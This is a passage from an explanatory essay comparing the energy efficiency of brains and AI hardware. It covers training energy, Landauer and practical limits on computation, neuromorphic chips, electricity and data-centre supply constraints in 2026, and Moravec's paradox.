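People and models also need energy to learn before they can do any work. Olin-Ammentorp counts the whole body's energy use towards human learning, because people learn by moving around and using their senses. Twenty-five years at 100 watts comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, which he finds is about what it takes to train a model with 10 billion parameters. That is plausible, because at Sharma's 1 trillion FLOP per joule, 22 megawatt-hours is enough for 8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training usually takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so this would be enough to train such a model on 1.3 trillion tokens.

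Training the largest models takes far more energy. Sharma estimates that a leading training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP uses about 83 gigawatt-hours, as much as the bodies of 3,800 people use in their first 25 years. His estimate uses the same assumed efficiency and leaves out the experiments and failed runs before the final one.

Unlike a person's upbringing, a model's training can be shared by any number of users. Once a model has more than 3,800 users, training it takes less energy per user than raising a person does. With 100 million users, each user's share is 0.83 kilowatt-hours, the same as a single coding task uses on Luo and colleagues' unshared server.

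The comparison can also be made per word. Suppose someone worked 2,000 hours a year for 40 years and talked at 200 words per minute the whole time. She would say 960 million words. The energy she used in her first 25 years, spread over those words, would add 82 joules to each, far more than the 6 joules her brain uses while saying it. The energy used to train the model falls to 82 joules per word once the model has written 3.7 trillion words, or 37,000 for each of 100 million users. If a developer replaced the model every year, each new model would have to write that many words within its year, which a popular service could probably achieve.

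Sharing helps much less when only one person or workplace needs the knowledge. A person learning a new job uses about 0.8 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, counting the whole body, and may get useful work done at the same time. Olin-Ammentorp points out that the brain changes only the regions involved in an experience, and that nobody has found an equally selective and efficient way to update a large language model. Developers can adjust a finished model with much less energy than training took, but most agents instead keep notes and earlier results as text, which the model has to process again at every step. Reread tokens made up 96% of the total in Hausfather's records. He assumes that each one takes a tenth of the energy of a new token, but an agent uses that energy again with every call.

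## How close are brains and chips to the physical limits on energy use?

Brains and chips both use millions of times more energy per operation than the physical minimum for erasing one bit. People who have studied the gap disagree about how much of it a working machine could close, and so about how much more computing a machine could do than a brain with the same energy.

### The cost of erasing a bit

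Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The reset reduces the cell's two possible states to one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of ways to arrange the atoms of the computer and its surroundings can't shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by absorbing heat, which gives their atoms more ways to move.

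Physicists express this in terms of entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) times the natural logarithm of the number of arrangements. Halving the cell's possible states lowers its entropy by k ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Heat raises their entropy by the amount of heat divided by the absolute temperature T. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the least heat is therefore

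kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules

This is the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an entry in an online notebook, calls the result "somewhat disputed". But Carlsmith believes that experts widely accept it, and several experiments appear to confirm it.

At the Landauer limit, a brain using 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The actual number must be lower, because perhaps 40% of that energy goes to upkeep such as making proteins and fats.

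### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Carlsmith's "limit method" turns this number into an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain. If a FLOP combines two 8-bit numbers and the computer keeps only the result, it erases at least 8 bits. Real circuits erase many more during the calculation, which lowers the number of operations that 20 watts could power.

| Bits erased per 8-bit operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
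|---|---|
| 8, the bare minimum | 9 × 10^20 |
| 512, in an efficient digital multiplier | 10^19 |
| 3,000, if each transistor in a typical multiplier erases one | 2 × 10^18 |

Carlsmith's bound of about 10^21 FLOP/s comes from the first row and is a million times his best guess for the computing power the brain's work requires.

The bound is valid only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need to do the same work, and Carlsmith says no law of physics guarantees this. A computer that adds 5 and 3 and keeps the 3 along with the 8 can always recover the 5, so it has erased nothing. In principle, a computer can do any computation in reversible steps like this one, with some extra memory and time. Factoring a product of two primes can take an enormous number of FLOPs but needn't erase any bits, because each product has only one pair of prime factors.

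Most of the experts Carlsmith asked still thought the number of bits the brain erases is far larger than the number of FLOPs a computer would need to match it. The physicist Jess Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, but a person may only need to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Jared Kaplan, another physicist, expected about one erasure per operation in any computing system, because a system can't do much with a single bit before discarding it. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, was less sure and thought some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible. Carlsmith agrees with the majority, but he admits that their best arguments concern hardware in general and barely depend on Landauer's principle.

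### Six orders of magnitude or one?

If a brain uses 20 watts for 70 trillion to 700 trillion synaptic events per second, each event takes 10 million to 100 million times the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. That is extremely wasteful if a synaptic event does the work of erasing one bit, but much less so if it does something that would take any practical device thousands of erasures.

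Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claimed in 2021 that the brain was about six orders of magnitude from the limit. He attributed the gap to the thousands of ions (charged atoms) that neurons pump in and out of each stretch of fibre. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, a long essay on the forum LessWrong, disagrees. It argues that a practical computer must switch reliably, calculate precisely and send signals along wires, each of which takes far more energy than kT ln 2. It concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of what is possible for a computer of its size. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a LessWrong reply, rejects all three parts of this argument.

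The table shows why they can differ so much. Its energies are in electronvolts (eV), a unit of 1.6 × 10^-19 joules that is convenient for describing single electrons.

| What the energy pays for | Energy in eV |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the Landauer limit | 0.02 |
| Erasing both inputs of an 8-bit multiplication, at the limit | 0.32 |
| All 512 erasures in an efficient digital multiplier, at the limit | 10 |
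| 3,000 transistors switching at 1 eV each | 3,000 |
| Cannell's analogue 8-bit multiplication | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| One synaptic event, if the events share all 20 watts | 180,000 to 1.8 million |

A reliable bit needs more energy than the Landauer limit of 0.02 eV. A switch holds a bit in place with an energy barrier, and random heat can push the bit over it. By Cannell's figures, a 0.02 eV barrier fails 49% of the time and a 0.1 eV barrier 1%. With barriers of about 1 eV, a GPU made of the smallest conceivable transistors would make about two errors a month. He therefore uses 1 eV as the energy needed for a reliable bit, 50 times the Landauer limit.

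According to the reply, a reliable bit does need a high barrier, but the computer doesn't have to waste the energy. A device could lower the barrier slowly, tip the bit into the 0 state and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy it had put in. Cannell answered that no conventional computer does this, and that reaching the limit itself would take almost unlimited time.

In *Refining Landauer's Stack* (2020), Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues calculated the least heat released by erasing a bit when the device's controls follow a time-symmetric sequence, one that would look the same if run backwards. This minimum far exceeds the Landauer limit and grows without bound as the error rate approaches zero. To avoid this, they propose a sequence that isn't symmetric. Reliability can therefore take a lot of energy, but how much depends on how engineers operate the switch. Cannell's factor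 of 50 is a fair allowance for conventional chips but isn't a law of physics.

In his second step, Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue multiplier, in which the size of a current represents a number. The current consists of separate charges that arrive partly at random, and the random part grows with the square root of their number. To tell 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, the synapse needs roughly 256 squared, or 65,000, charges. At 0.1 eV each, they take about 6,500 eV. On this basis, he estimates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

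According to the reply, a computer need not multiply this way, since a digital multiplication could use as little as 0.32 eV. But that figure counts only the erasure of the inputs. Counting Carlsmith's 512 erasures gives about 10 eV, and counting 3,000 transistors at Cannell's 1 eV each gives 3,000 eV, half the energy of the analogue version. Cannell's estimate is therefore reasonable for conventional hardware if synapses need 8 bits of precision. He cites measurements of around 5 bits, which would take only about 1,000 charges. But he thinks the most precise synapses account for most of the total, because each extra bit quadruples the energy needed, so the estimate depends on how common those synapses are.

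### What it costs to send a signal

The brain uses more energy for communication than for computation. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) cites estimates that the cortex's grey matter, which contains its cell bodies and most of its synapses, runs on about 3 watts. Of this, 1.67 watts go to communication, 0.05 watts (less than 2%) to computation, and the rest to changes in synapses.

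Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along and pay the price of a bit at every step. At 0.1 to 1 eV per tile, sending one bit one millimetre costs about 10 to 100 femtojoules (a femtojoule, or fJ, is 10^-15 joules). Chip wires do use about this much. His figures imply roughly a billion metres of fibre in the brain, carrying 10 bits per second on average:

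10^12 millimetres × 10 bits per second × 100 fJ = 1 watt

With up to a watt for the synapses, the minimum comes to about 2 watts, a tenth of what the brain uses.

This is the weakest of the three steps, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. The reply gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes, another of Cannell's critics, objected to the tiles. In a chip wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole length, so no part copies a bit from its neighbour.

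Erdil suggested looking for a real cable that beats the supposed minimum, and a commenter called spxtr found one. As *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes, he took the maker's specifications for 100 metres of a rigid coaxial cable and assumed a signal of 1 watt at 5 gigahertz. About 0.9 watts turn into heat along the way. By the standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the cable could carry 160 billion bits per second, and so

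0.9 watts / (1.6 × 10^11 bits per second × 10^5 millimetres) ≈ 0.06 fJ per bit per millimetre

That is nearly 200 times lower than Cannell's lowest figure. The cable is much too thick for a chip, and the calculation assumes perfect coding and ignores the energy used by the circuits at each end. But a counterexample this large still refutes a claimed minimum for electronic wires. The organiser of the contest, a self-described layman who had once given a talk on Cannell's views, concluded that the tile model was "likely invalid".

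The estimate of 10 to 100 fJ still describes wires on chips well. Unlike metal wires, nerve fibres must also use energy to regenerate a spike as it travels, by letting ions in and pumping them out again. Yudkowsky was right that this is far from the thermodynamic limit. Cannell later agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", which is a claim about engineering.

### Efficient circuits, wasteful methods

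Neither side's figures measure how efficiently a brain thinks. A circuit could use the least energy possible for each operation and still waste nearly all its energy if its method took a trillion operations when ten would be enough.

Mental arithmetic is an extreme case. Carlsmith notes that a brain needs a great many spikes to multiply two 32-bit numbers, which have up to ten digits each, while a computer needs a single FLOP. A person who needed ten minutes for this would use 12,000 joules of brain energy. A chip would use around a trillionth of a joule, 10^16 times less, although each of its operations uses about as much energy as a synaptic event.

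Brains didn't evolve to multiply, so the example shows only how large such differences can be. Fewer operations also explain why language models can use less energy per word than a brain. Google's reported 33-fold cut in energy per prompt in a year was also much too fast for better transistors to explain.

Cannell believes that the brain's methods are also efficient, because evolution produced both its circuits and the way they learn. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware. A commenter on the reply objected that people differ far more in what they can do than in how much energy their brains use, which suggests that most brains' software is well short of the best possible. Cannell attributed much of the difference to what each person has learned. Either way, the most capable people show that a brain can do more on 20 watts than most do, and nobody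 knows how much more a better method could achieve.

### Smaller numbers and shorter wires

In the 1940s a computer used about 100 joules per operation. According to Katti and colleagues, this fell to microjoules in early personal computers, nanojoules in the Pentium III and picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in accelerators such as NVIDIA's P100, a drop of about 14 orders of magnitude. Efficiency doubled every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. Progress is now slowing as chips approach the limit of CMOS, the technology used in nearly all present chips. That limit is usually estimated at about 100 femtojoules (fJ), or 0.1 picojoules, per operation. At the old pace, getting from one picojoule to the limit would take just over five years. Rubin's peak rating already works out at about 140 fJ per 8-bit operation.

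The floor of 100 fJ is still about 35 million times the Landauer limit. Spread over 3,000 transistors, that is about 200 eV each, which fits Cannell's estimate that a switching transistor in a 2021 GPU moves a few hundred electrons. If 1 eV is enough for a reliable switch, conventional chips could become up to 200 times more energy-efficient. Cannell expects a smaller gain, perhaps tenfold, because the wires between transistors also use energy.

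Chips in use could improve by more than that, because the language model measured in the previous section used about 24 times as much energy per FLOP as the floor. Engineers could save a lot of energy just by keeping the arithmetic units busy and moving less data.

Some of the recent efficiency gains came from using shorter numbers. A 32-bit multiplier takes over 20,000 transistors and an 8-bit one about 3,000, and shorter numbers also take less energy to move. Going from 8 bits to 4 doubles the operations per joule on NVIDIA's B200, according to the peak ratings Sharma lists. Designers can't halve the length many more times, since a number needs at least one bit, and Cannell cites research suggesting that networks need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well.

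Chips could save more energy on moving data. Cannell calculates that a GPU fetching a brain-sized network's weights, 10^15 bits, from memory 3 centimetres away would use 3,000 joules each time. Doing so 100 times per second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain uses each weight where it is stored and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, which he estimates takes one ten-thousandth of the energy.

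Neuromorphic hardware copies this arrangement. Some designs place small blocks of memory beside the computing circuits. Others compute inside the memory, for example by storing a weight as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. Applying a voltage to the device produces a current equal to voltage times conductance, so it multiplies without fetching the weight. Many neuromorphic chips also send signals only when a unit fires. The table shows energy per operation, converted from the ratings that Katti and colleagues collected.

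| Chip | Energy per operation | Trillion operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Loihi 2 | 67 fJ | 33.9 | 2.3 watts |
| IBM HERMES, low precision | 102 fJ | 63.1 | 6.5 watts |
| SpiNNaker2 | 156 fJ | 4.6 | 0.7 watts |
| NVIDIA H100 | 177 fJ | 3,958 | 700 watts |
| IBM HERMES, high precision | 403 fJ | 16.1 | 6.5 watts |
| IBM TrueNorth (2014) | 2,500 fJ | 0.026 | 0.07 watts |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 108,000 fJ | 0.052 | 5.6 watts |

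These figures are the chip designers' own ratings, and an operation on one chip isn't always equivalent to an operation on another. The H100's energy per operation doubles without its shortcut for networks with many zeros. Loihi 2 is a CMOS chip, yet its figure is below the supposed floor for CMOS, so the floor also depends on what counts as an operation.

Even so, the best neuromorphic chip is only about three to five times more efficient than the H100, a small gain for such a different design. HERMES beats the H100 only at low precision, and BrainScaleS-2, a research platform built with much older manufacturing technology, is hundreds of times less efficient. It would take more than 100 Loihi 2 chips to match one H100's rated speed.

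Neuromorphic chips also do badly at the work that uses the most energy today. Katti and colleagues don't expect them to join GPUs in data centres soon, because neuromorphic chips lack the scale, the software and the ability to batch many users' requests. Networks of spiking units are hard to train, so developers usually train a model on GPUs and then copy it to the neuromorphic chip. Computing in memory also suffers from small differences between analogue devices.

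Neuromorphic chips are better suited to small machines that must react immediately on little power. Researchers have used Intel's first Loihi chip to steer an insect-sized drone by sight, and a SpiNNaker system modelled on ant navigation to recognise routes through vegetation. GPUs use less energy per request when they process many users' requests together, which they could not do in either task.

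### How far could machines pass the brain?

If Cannell is right, engineers using conventional methods could beat the brain's energy efficiency by perhaps a factor of ten. An AI that reached human level would then have little room to improve its hardware, so he expects it to improve gradually. A gap of six orders of magnitude would instead leave room for about two decades of progress at the recent pace, and AI systems that designed chips might make that progress much faster.

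A 100-megawatt data centre could run the equivalent of five million brains at the brain's efficiency. It might run 50 million at Cannell's limit, and it could run five trillion if it were a million times more efficient than the brain.

Conventional computers can't reach the last of these figures. In the discussion below the reply, Cannell points out that wires account for about 90% of the energy in his estimates, so even perfect wires would bring only a tenfold gain. Going much further would take reversible computing, in which a machine keeps enough information to run each step backwards and recovers most of the energy it put in. Riedel told Carlsmith that the extra memory and time needn't be large. Cannell expects such machines to be bulky, slow and easily disturbed by heat, and he doubts they will matter soon.

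Superconducting wires, which carry current without resistance, would avoid some of the losses but have to be kept very cold. Cooling the whole computer would also lower the Landauer limit, which is proportional to temperature. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit is a quarter of its value in the brain. But even a perfect refrigerator in a warm room would use all the energy the colder computer saved on erasing bits.

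A limit on efficiency also doesn't limit a computer's size or speed. Cannell calculates that a computer as efficient as the brain but a thousand times faster would draw about 10 kilowatts. A 100-megawatt site could run 10,000 of them. He thinks speed may be the greatest advantage of digital minds. The brain evolved to run on the food our ancestors could find, whereas a company can buy as much electricity as the grid will supply.

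## Will electricity supply limit how much AI can run?

Shortages of grid connections and equipment are slowing the construction of data centres in late 2026. The world already generates enough electricity to run a great many AI systems. The number depends on how much computing power a humanlike system needs, and estimates of that differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Data centres and 8.2 billion brains

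The world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's summary *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts (GW). The brains of 8.2 billion people, at 20 watts each, use about 164 GW, so data centres draw about a third as much power as all human brains together.

Most of that power goes to data-centre work other than AI, such as streaming video, processing payments and running company software. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, by Spencer and Singh, projects that AI-focused data centres will use about 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025. This implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, an average of 17 GW, which is about a tenth of the power used by all human brains.

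AI's power use is no longer tiny compared with that of human brains. It is now about a tenth as large, and if Spencer and Singh are right about 2030, it will be about a third as large by then. These ratios would also tell us how much thinking AI does compared with people only if chips and brains used the same energy for the same work.

### How many brains is a gigawatt?

A gigawatt would power 50 million human brains. It would also power 400,000 Rubin accelerators, based on NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 in a 100-megawatt site. At their peak 8-bit rating, these accelerators together perform 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the FLOP/s assumed for one brain gives the number of "brain equivalents".

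Chips in use fall well short of their ratings, so the table also uses two lower efficiency figures. The first is Sharma's allowance of 1 trillion FLOP per joule. For the second, Chung and colleagues' measurements of a language model imply about 0.4 trillion, but the GPU may account for only half of a data centre's energy, so the table uses 0.2 trillion.

| FLOP per joule | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^17 FLOP/s |
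|---|---|---|---|
| 7 trillion (Rubin's peak) | 700 million | 7 million | 70,000 |
| 1 trillion (Sharma) | 100 million | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 0.2 trillion (model in use) | 20 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |

The choice of chip efficiency changes the answer by a factor of 35, and the choice of brain estimate by a factor of 10,000. The brain estimate matters for real sites too. The New Carlisle data centre, which Epoch AI rates as equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, has the peak computing power of 140 million, 1.4 million or 14,000 brains, depending on whether the low, middle or high brain estimate is used.

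The count is much lower when based on memory. The 400,000 Rubins have about 115,000 terabytes of fast memory in total, enough to hold the synaptic weights of only 200 to 2,000 brains by Olin-Ammentorp's estimate. But copies of one model can share its weights, so if each distinct mind needed as much storage as a brain, a gigawatt might run millions of copies of the same mind but only a couple of thousand different ones.

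### Is there enough energy for human-level AI?

Some people argue that machines use so much more energy than brains that human-level AI will be impossible, or too rare to matter. The argument looks strong when based on a supercomputer such as Frontier, which drew 21 megawatts. According to IEA figures in Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026), the world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025. That is an average of 3.3 terawatts (TW), enough to run only about 155,000 Frontiers.

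But Frontier is a poor model for a human-level machine, because it had far more computing power than Carlsmith thinks a brain's work requires. It also used nearly 90 times as much energy per operation as Rubin's peak rating implies, partly because scientific computing needs numbers with more digits.

Cannell, who thinks the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency, considers a less extreme case. He assumes that one human-level system uses 20 kilowatts, a thousand times the power of a brain, and notes that the world produces less than 5 TW. That would run at most 250 million systems. The IEA's figure of 3.3 TW lowers the limit to about 160 million.

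If each human-level AI system needed 20 kilowatts, all the world's electricity would run 160 million of them. A machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000, so these systems would work as many hours as 700 million employees. But AI would not get all the world's electricity. The 17 GW that AI-focused data centres used in 2025 would run 850,000 systems, which would work as many hours as 3.7 million employees. The 53 GW projected for 2030 would raise this to about 12 million employees. If the systems never became more efficient, electricity would keep human-level AI to a small share of the world's work for years.

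Whether 20 kilowatts is too high or too low again depends on how much computing power the brain has. Twenty kilowatts can run eight Rubins, whose combined peak of 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s is above the top of Carlsmith's range. At the efficiency of the model in use, however, it supports only 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That is four times Carlsmith's best guess, but reaching the top of his range, 10^17 FLOP/s, would take 500 kilowatts.

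One of Cannell's critics argued that even a 20-kilowatt system would cost less to power than the minimum wage, and Cannell largely agreed. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $2 an hour, while the federal minimum wage in the United States is $7.25. A 500-kilowatt system would cost $50 an hour to power, more than most people earn, so the critic's point holds for most of Carlsmith's range but not at the top.

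The equipment costs much more than the electricity. Spencer and Singh put the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre, including the computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, which is five to ten times the figure for a nuclear power station. At that rate, a 20-kilowatt system would cost $800,000 to $1 million. Spread over five years of continuous use, that is $18 to $23 an hour before interest. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total hourly cost, including electricity, by a tenth at most.

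Sharma reaches a similar conclusion from the world's total energy use of 20 TW. At 1 trillion FLOP per joule, that would support 2 × 10^25 FLOP/s, or 2 billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each. He concludes that machine thinking is limited by how people choose to use energy, not by how much they have. But his total counts every joule of fuel as electricity. Actual electricity consumption is about a sixth as large, which reduces his estimate to about 330 million brains.

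### What is holding up construction

Data centres are growing quickly despite the shortages. The IEA expects them to use 1,000 TWh in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025, according to its *World Energy Outlook 2026*. It expects AI-optimised sites to account for about 75% of the increase. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that the agency was tracking 93 large AI sites with a combined capacity of 17 GW in September 2026. They had less than 2 GW two years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, and will have about 50 GW when complete.

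The projection would be higher if builders could get everything they ordered. The table gives Spencer and Singh's figures for the main shortages.

| What builders need | How long it takes, or how much there is |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |
| Gas turbine | About 5 years |
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years on average |
| New chip factory | About 2 years |
| High-bandwidth memory | Enough for about 25 GW of AI servers per year through 2027 |

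Accelerators read model weights from high-bandwidth memory, a fast memory that takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while inventories fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. The shortage would be far worse if AI needed as much storage as a brain, because a single system would then fill the memory of at least 200 Rubin accelerators.

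Grid connections are the most visible problem, especially in Texas. Requests from large users to join the state's main grid rose from 63 GW in December 2024 to more than 230 GW in January 2026. By August they had reached 474 GW from over 1,800 projects, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 GW.

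On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every project in the queue. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists what developers must disclose, including their finances, owners, and use of power and water. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed the study that would determine how much power the first group of projects could have. Later that month, ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

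Developers will build far less than the queue contains. Data centres account for about 427 GW of it, while all the data centres in the world have a capacity of about 120 GW. Spencer and Singh warn that only a limited and uncertain share of such requests may turn into real projects. An audit that removed speculative requests could speed up the rest.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) notes that the order may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. But a site without a grid connection needs spare generators in case some fail. The IEA calculates that such sites must build 30% to 70% more gas capacity than they use, and turbines are scarce. The IEA expects on-site gas plants to supply 15 to 27 GW to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United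 States.

People disagree about whether chips or power are the tighter limit. In the discussion of his 20-kilowatt system, Cannell called GPU production by far the main bottleneck, while Tom's Hardware names power grids. Both can be right. A full grid stops construction in one region, but a developer can take its chips elsewhere, whereas a memory shortage affects every site in the world. The IEA bases its projections on server shipments, and its main projection assumes close to the 25 GW per year that memory makers can support.

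### Slower growth or a ceiling?

The shortages in the table slow AI's growth but don't set a total it can never exceed. A turbine with a five-year wait still arrives eventually, and manufacturers can build more factories. The IEA expects the shortages to ease over time, and it thinks data centres' electricity use could grow faster than its main projection after 2030.

The world is also adding far more generating capacity than data centres need. Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency (IEA), expects 12,000 GW of new capacity in the next ten years, compared with 5,000 GW in the last ten, Infobae reports. The IEA expects data centres to add about 120 GW by 2030. Power stations, especially solar farms, don't run at full capacity all the time, but the difference is still very large. Getting the power to a particular site is harder, and more than 2,500 GW of power plants, storage and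 large users are waiting for grid connections.

Computing could grow even if the electricity supply didn't. Spencer and Singh find that leading AI chips have delivered 30% to 40% more performance per watt each year. If that continued for five years, chips would do about four to five times as much arithmetic per watt. With three times as much electricity as well, AI-focused data centres would do 11 to 16 times as much arithmetic in 2030 as in 2025.

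There are two reasons to take the limits more seriously. The first is that voters could limit how much gets built, not just delay it. In the second quarter of 2025, 20 American data center projects worth $98 billion were blocked or delayed over concerns about local effects. New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Such measures can push construction to other states or countries, but they would limit the total if enough places adopted and kept them.

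The other is that AI has depended on computation growing much faster than any power grid can. The computation used to train leading language models has increased about fivefold per year. With chips improving by 35% per year, a training run of the same length would need 3.7 times as much power each year. If a run filled one average site among the IEA's 93 today, a run in about three and a half years would need the present capacity of all 93, and less than a year after that a run would need the whole 50 GW planned. Developers could train for longer or find better algorithms, but they couldn't keep increasing computation at the old rate.

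## Are brains optimised for the tasks machines find hardest?

Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't outline each cat in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s. People find the multiplication very hard and outlining the cats easy. Moravec described this reversal in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, and it became known as Moravec's paradox. The psychologist Steven Pinker later summarised it as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard", a line quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*.

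### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has had all that time to improve the circuits involved. Abstract thought, by his reckoning, may be less than 100,000 years old. The brain should therefore use its neurons very efficiently for catching a ball and very inefficiently for long division. For any task, then,

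computing power a machine needs ≈ the brain's computing power × the fraction the brain uses effectively

For perception and movement, the fraction should be close to 1, so a machine needs nearly as much computing power as the parts of the brain that handle these tasks. For arithmetic and chess, the fraction should be small, so a machine with little computing power is enough.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec quantified the second half of this claim. He rated a person's general ability to calculate at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. He rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS by multiplying the 200 million positions it examined per second by the roughly 16,000 instructions that programs on ordinary computers used per position. He also mentioned EQP, a program that ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and in 1996 proved an algebra conjecture that had eluded mathematicians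 for sixty years.

| Task | Computing power | Share of Moravec's 100 million MIPS for a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at a person's pace | under 0.000001 MIPS | under 1 in 100 trillion |
| Proving the Robbins conjecture (EQP) | 50 MIPS | 1 in 2 million |
| Chess at Kasparov's level (Deep Blue) | 3 million MIPS | about 1 in 30 |

The arithmetic figure is the most convincing, because no plausible estimate of the brain's computing power would bring the fraction close to 1. EQP's result is also striking, because the program carried out about 1.5 × 10^14 instructions in five weeks, which the brain could do in 1.5 seconds by Moravec's estimate. But this was one problem, and a program that could do mathematics in general was still decades away. The chess figure reflects the computing power one design used in 1997. A program that chose its moves more cleverly would need less, which would make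 the brain look worse at chess.

The evidence that perception needs near-brain computing power is weaker. Moravec's evidence comes from the retina, but he also used the retina to convert neurons into instructions, so the retina comes out as fully efficient by definition. Carlsmith's guesses about image recognition provide a rough independent check. They scale up to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, and his best guess for the brain is 10^15. By these figures, brains and machines are within a factor of ten of each other at image recognition, compared with a factor of about 100 trillion at arithmetic. His inputs could be badly wrong and the gap would still be far smaller for image recognition than for arithmetic.

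*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) concludes from the same contrast that human intelligence isn't general. It argues that people adapt very well within the range of tasks they evolved for, and that a chess champion seems brilliant only in comparison with other people.

Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that slowly floods as computers get faster. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Theorem proving and social interaction now look misplaced. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but machines didn't solve the most famous problems in mathematics until 2026, so some theorem proving belonged much higher than chess. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation, at least in writing, long before robots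 had good hands.

### Erdil's revision

A skill's age alone can't explain how hard it is for machines. Erdil points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill must also have been valuable enough for selection to keep improving it. Sight and movement were, but communication wasn't, because an animal that communicates well gains little while the rest of its species does it badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent for selection to have optimised it. Selection is slow even under heavy pressure. In laboratory experiments, bacteria that resist an antibiotic can take hundreds of generations to predominate.

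Erdil also considers data important. A machine with a worse learning method can make up for it by training on far more examples than a person sees in a lifetime. He therefore expects automation to come first in tasks where data are plentiful and natural selection has done little to optimise the brain.

Nobody can measure directly how strongly selection acted on a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at the gap between average people and the best, given equal training. The gap should be small where selection has been strong, because nearly everyone is good. For example, one mathematician might well be ten times as productive as another, but one person's metabolism won't be ten times as efficient as another's. This would also explain why the paradox surprises people, since we call a task easy when almost everybody does it well, however much computation it takes.

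A commenter on a forum copy of Erdil's essay objected that people's ability to move also varies enormously, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another replied that the theory concerns walking and running, not gymnastics. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could perhaps walk it in nine, which is 4.5 times as long. But 4.5 times as much thinking time wouldn't let a random person beat a top chess player. The reply is fair, but the measure has a weakness, because gaps in running and chess have no common unit and the result depends on the units chosen.

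Erdil's argument also depends on evolution having had room to keep improving old skills. If the first decent design for an eye had been close to the best possible, another hundred million years would have added little. He takes machines' poor performance at some tasks as a sign that there was room, though he admits this isn't decisive. This reasoning is also partly circular, because the theory is meant to explain that poor performance.

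### Can a genome hold a skill?

Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode "a billion years of experience". Taken literally, this can't be right, since genes can't store the brain's weights. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10^9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 750 million bytes

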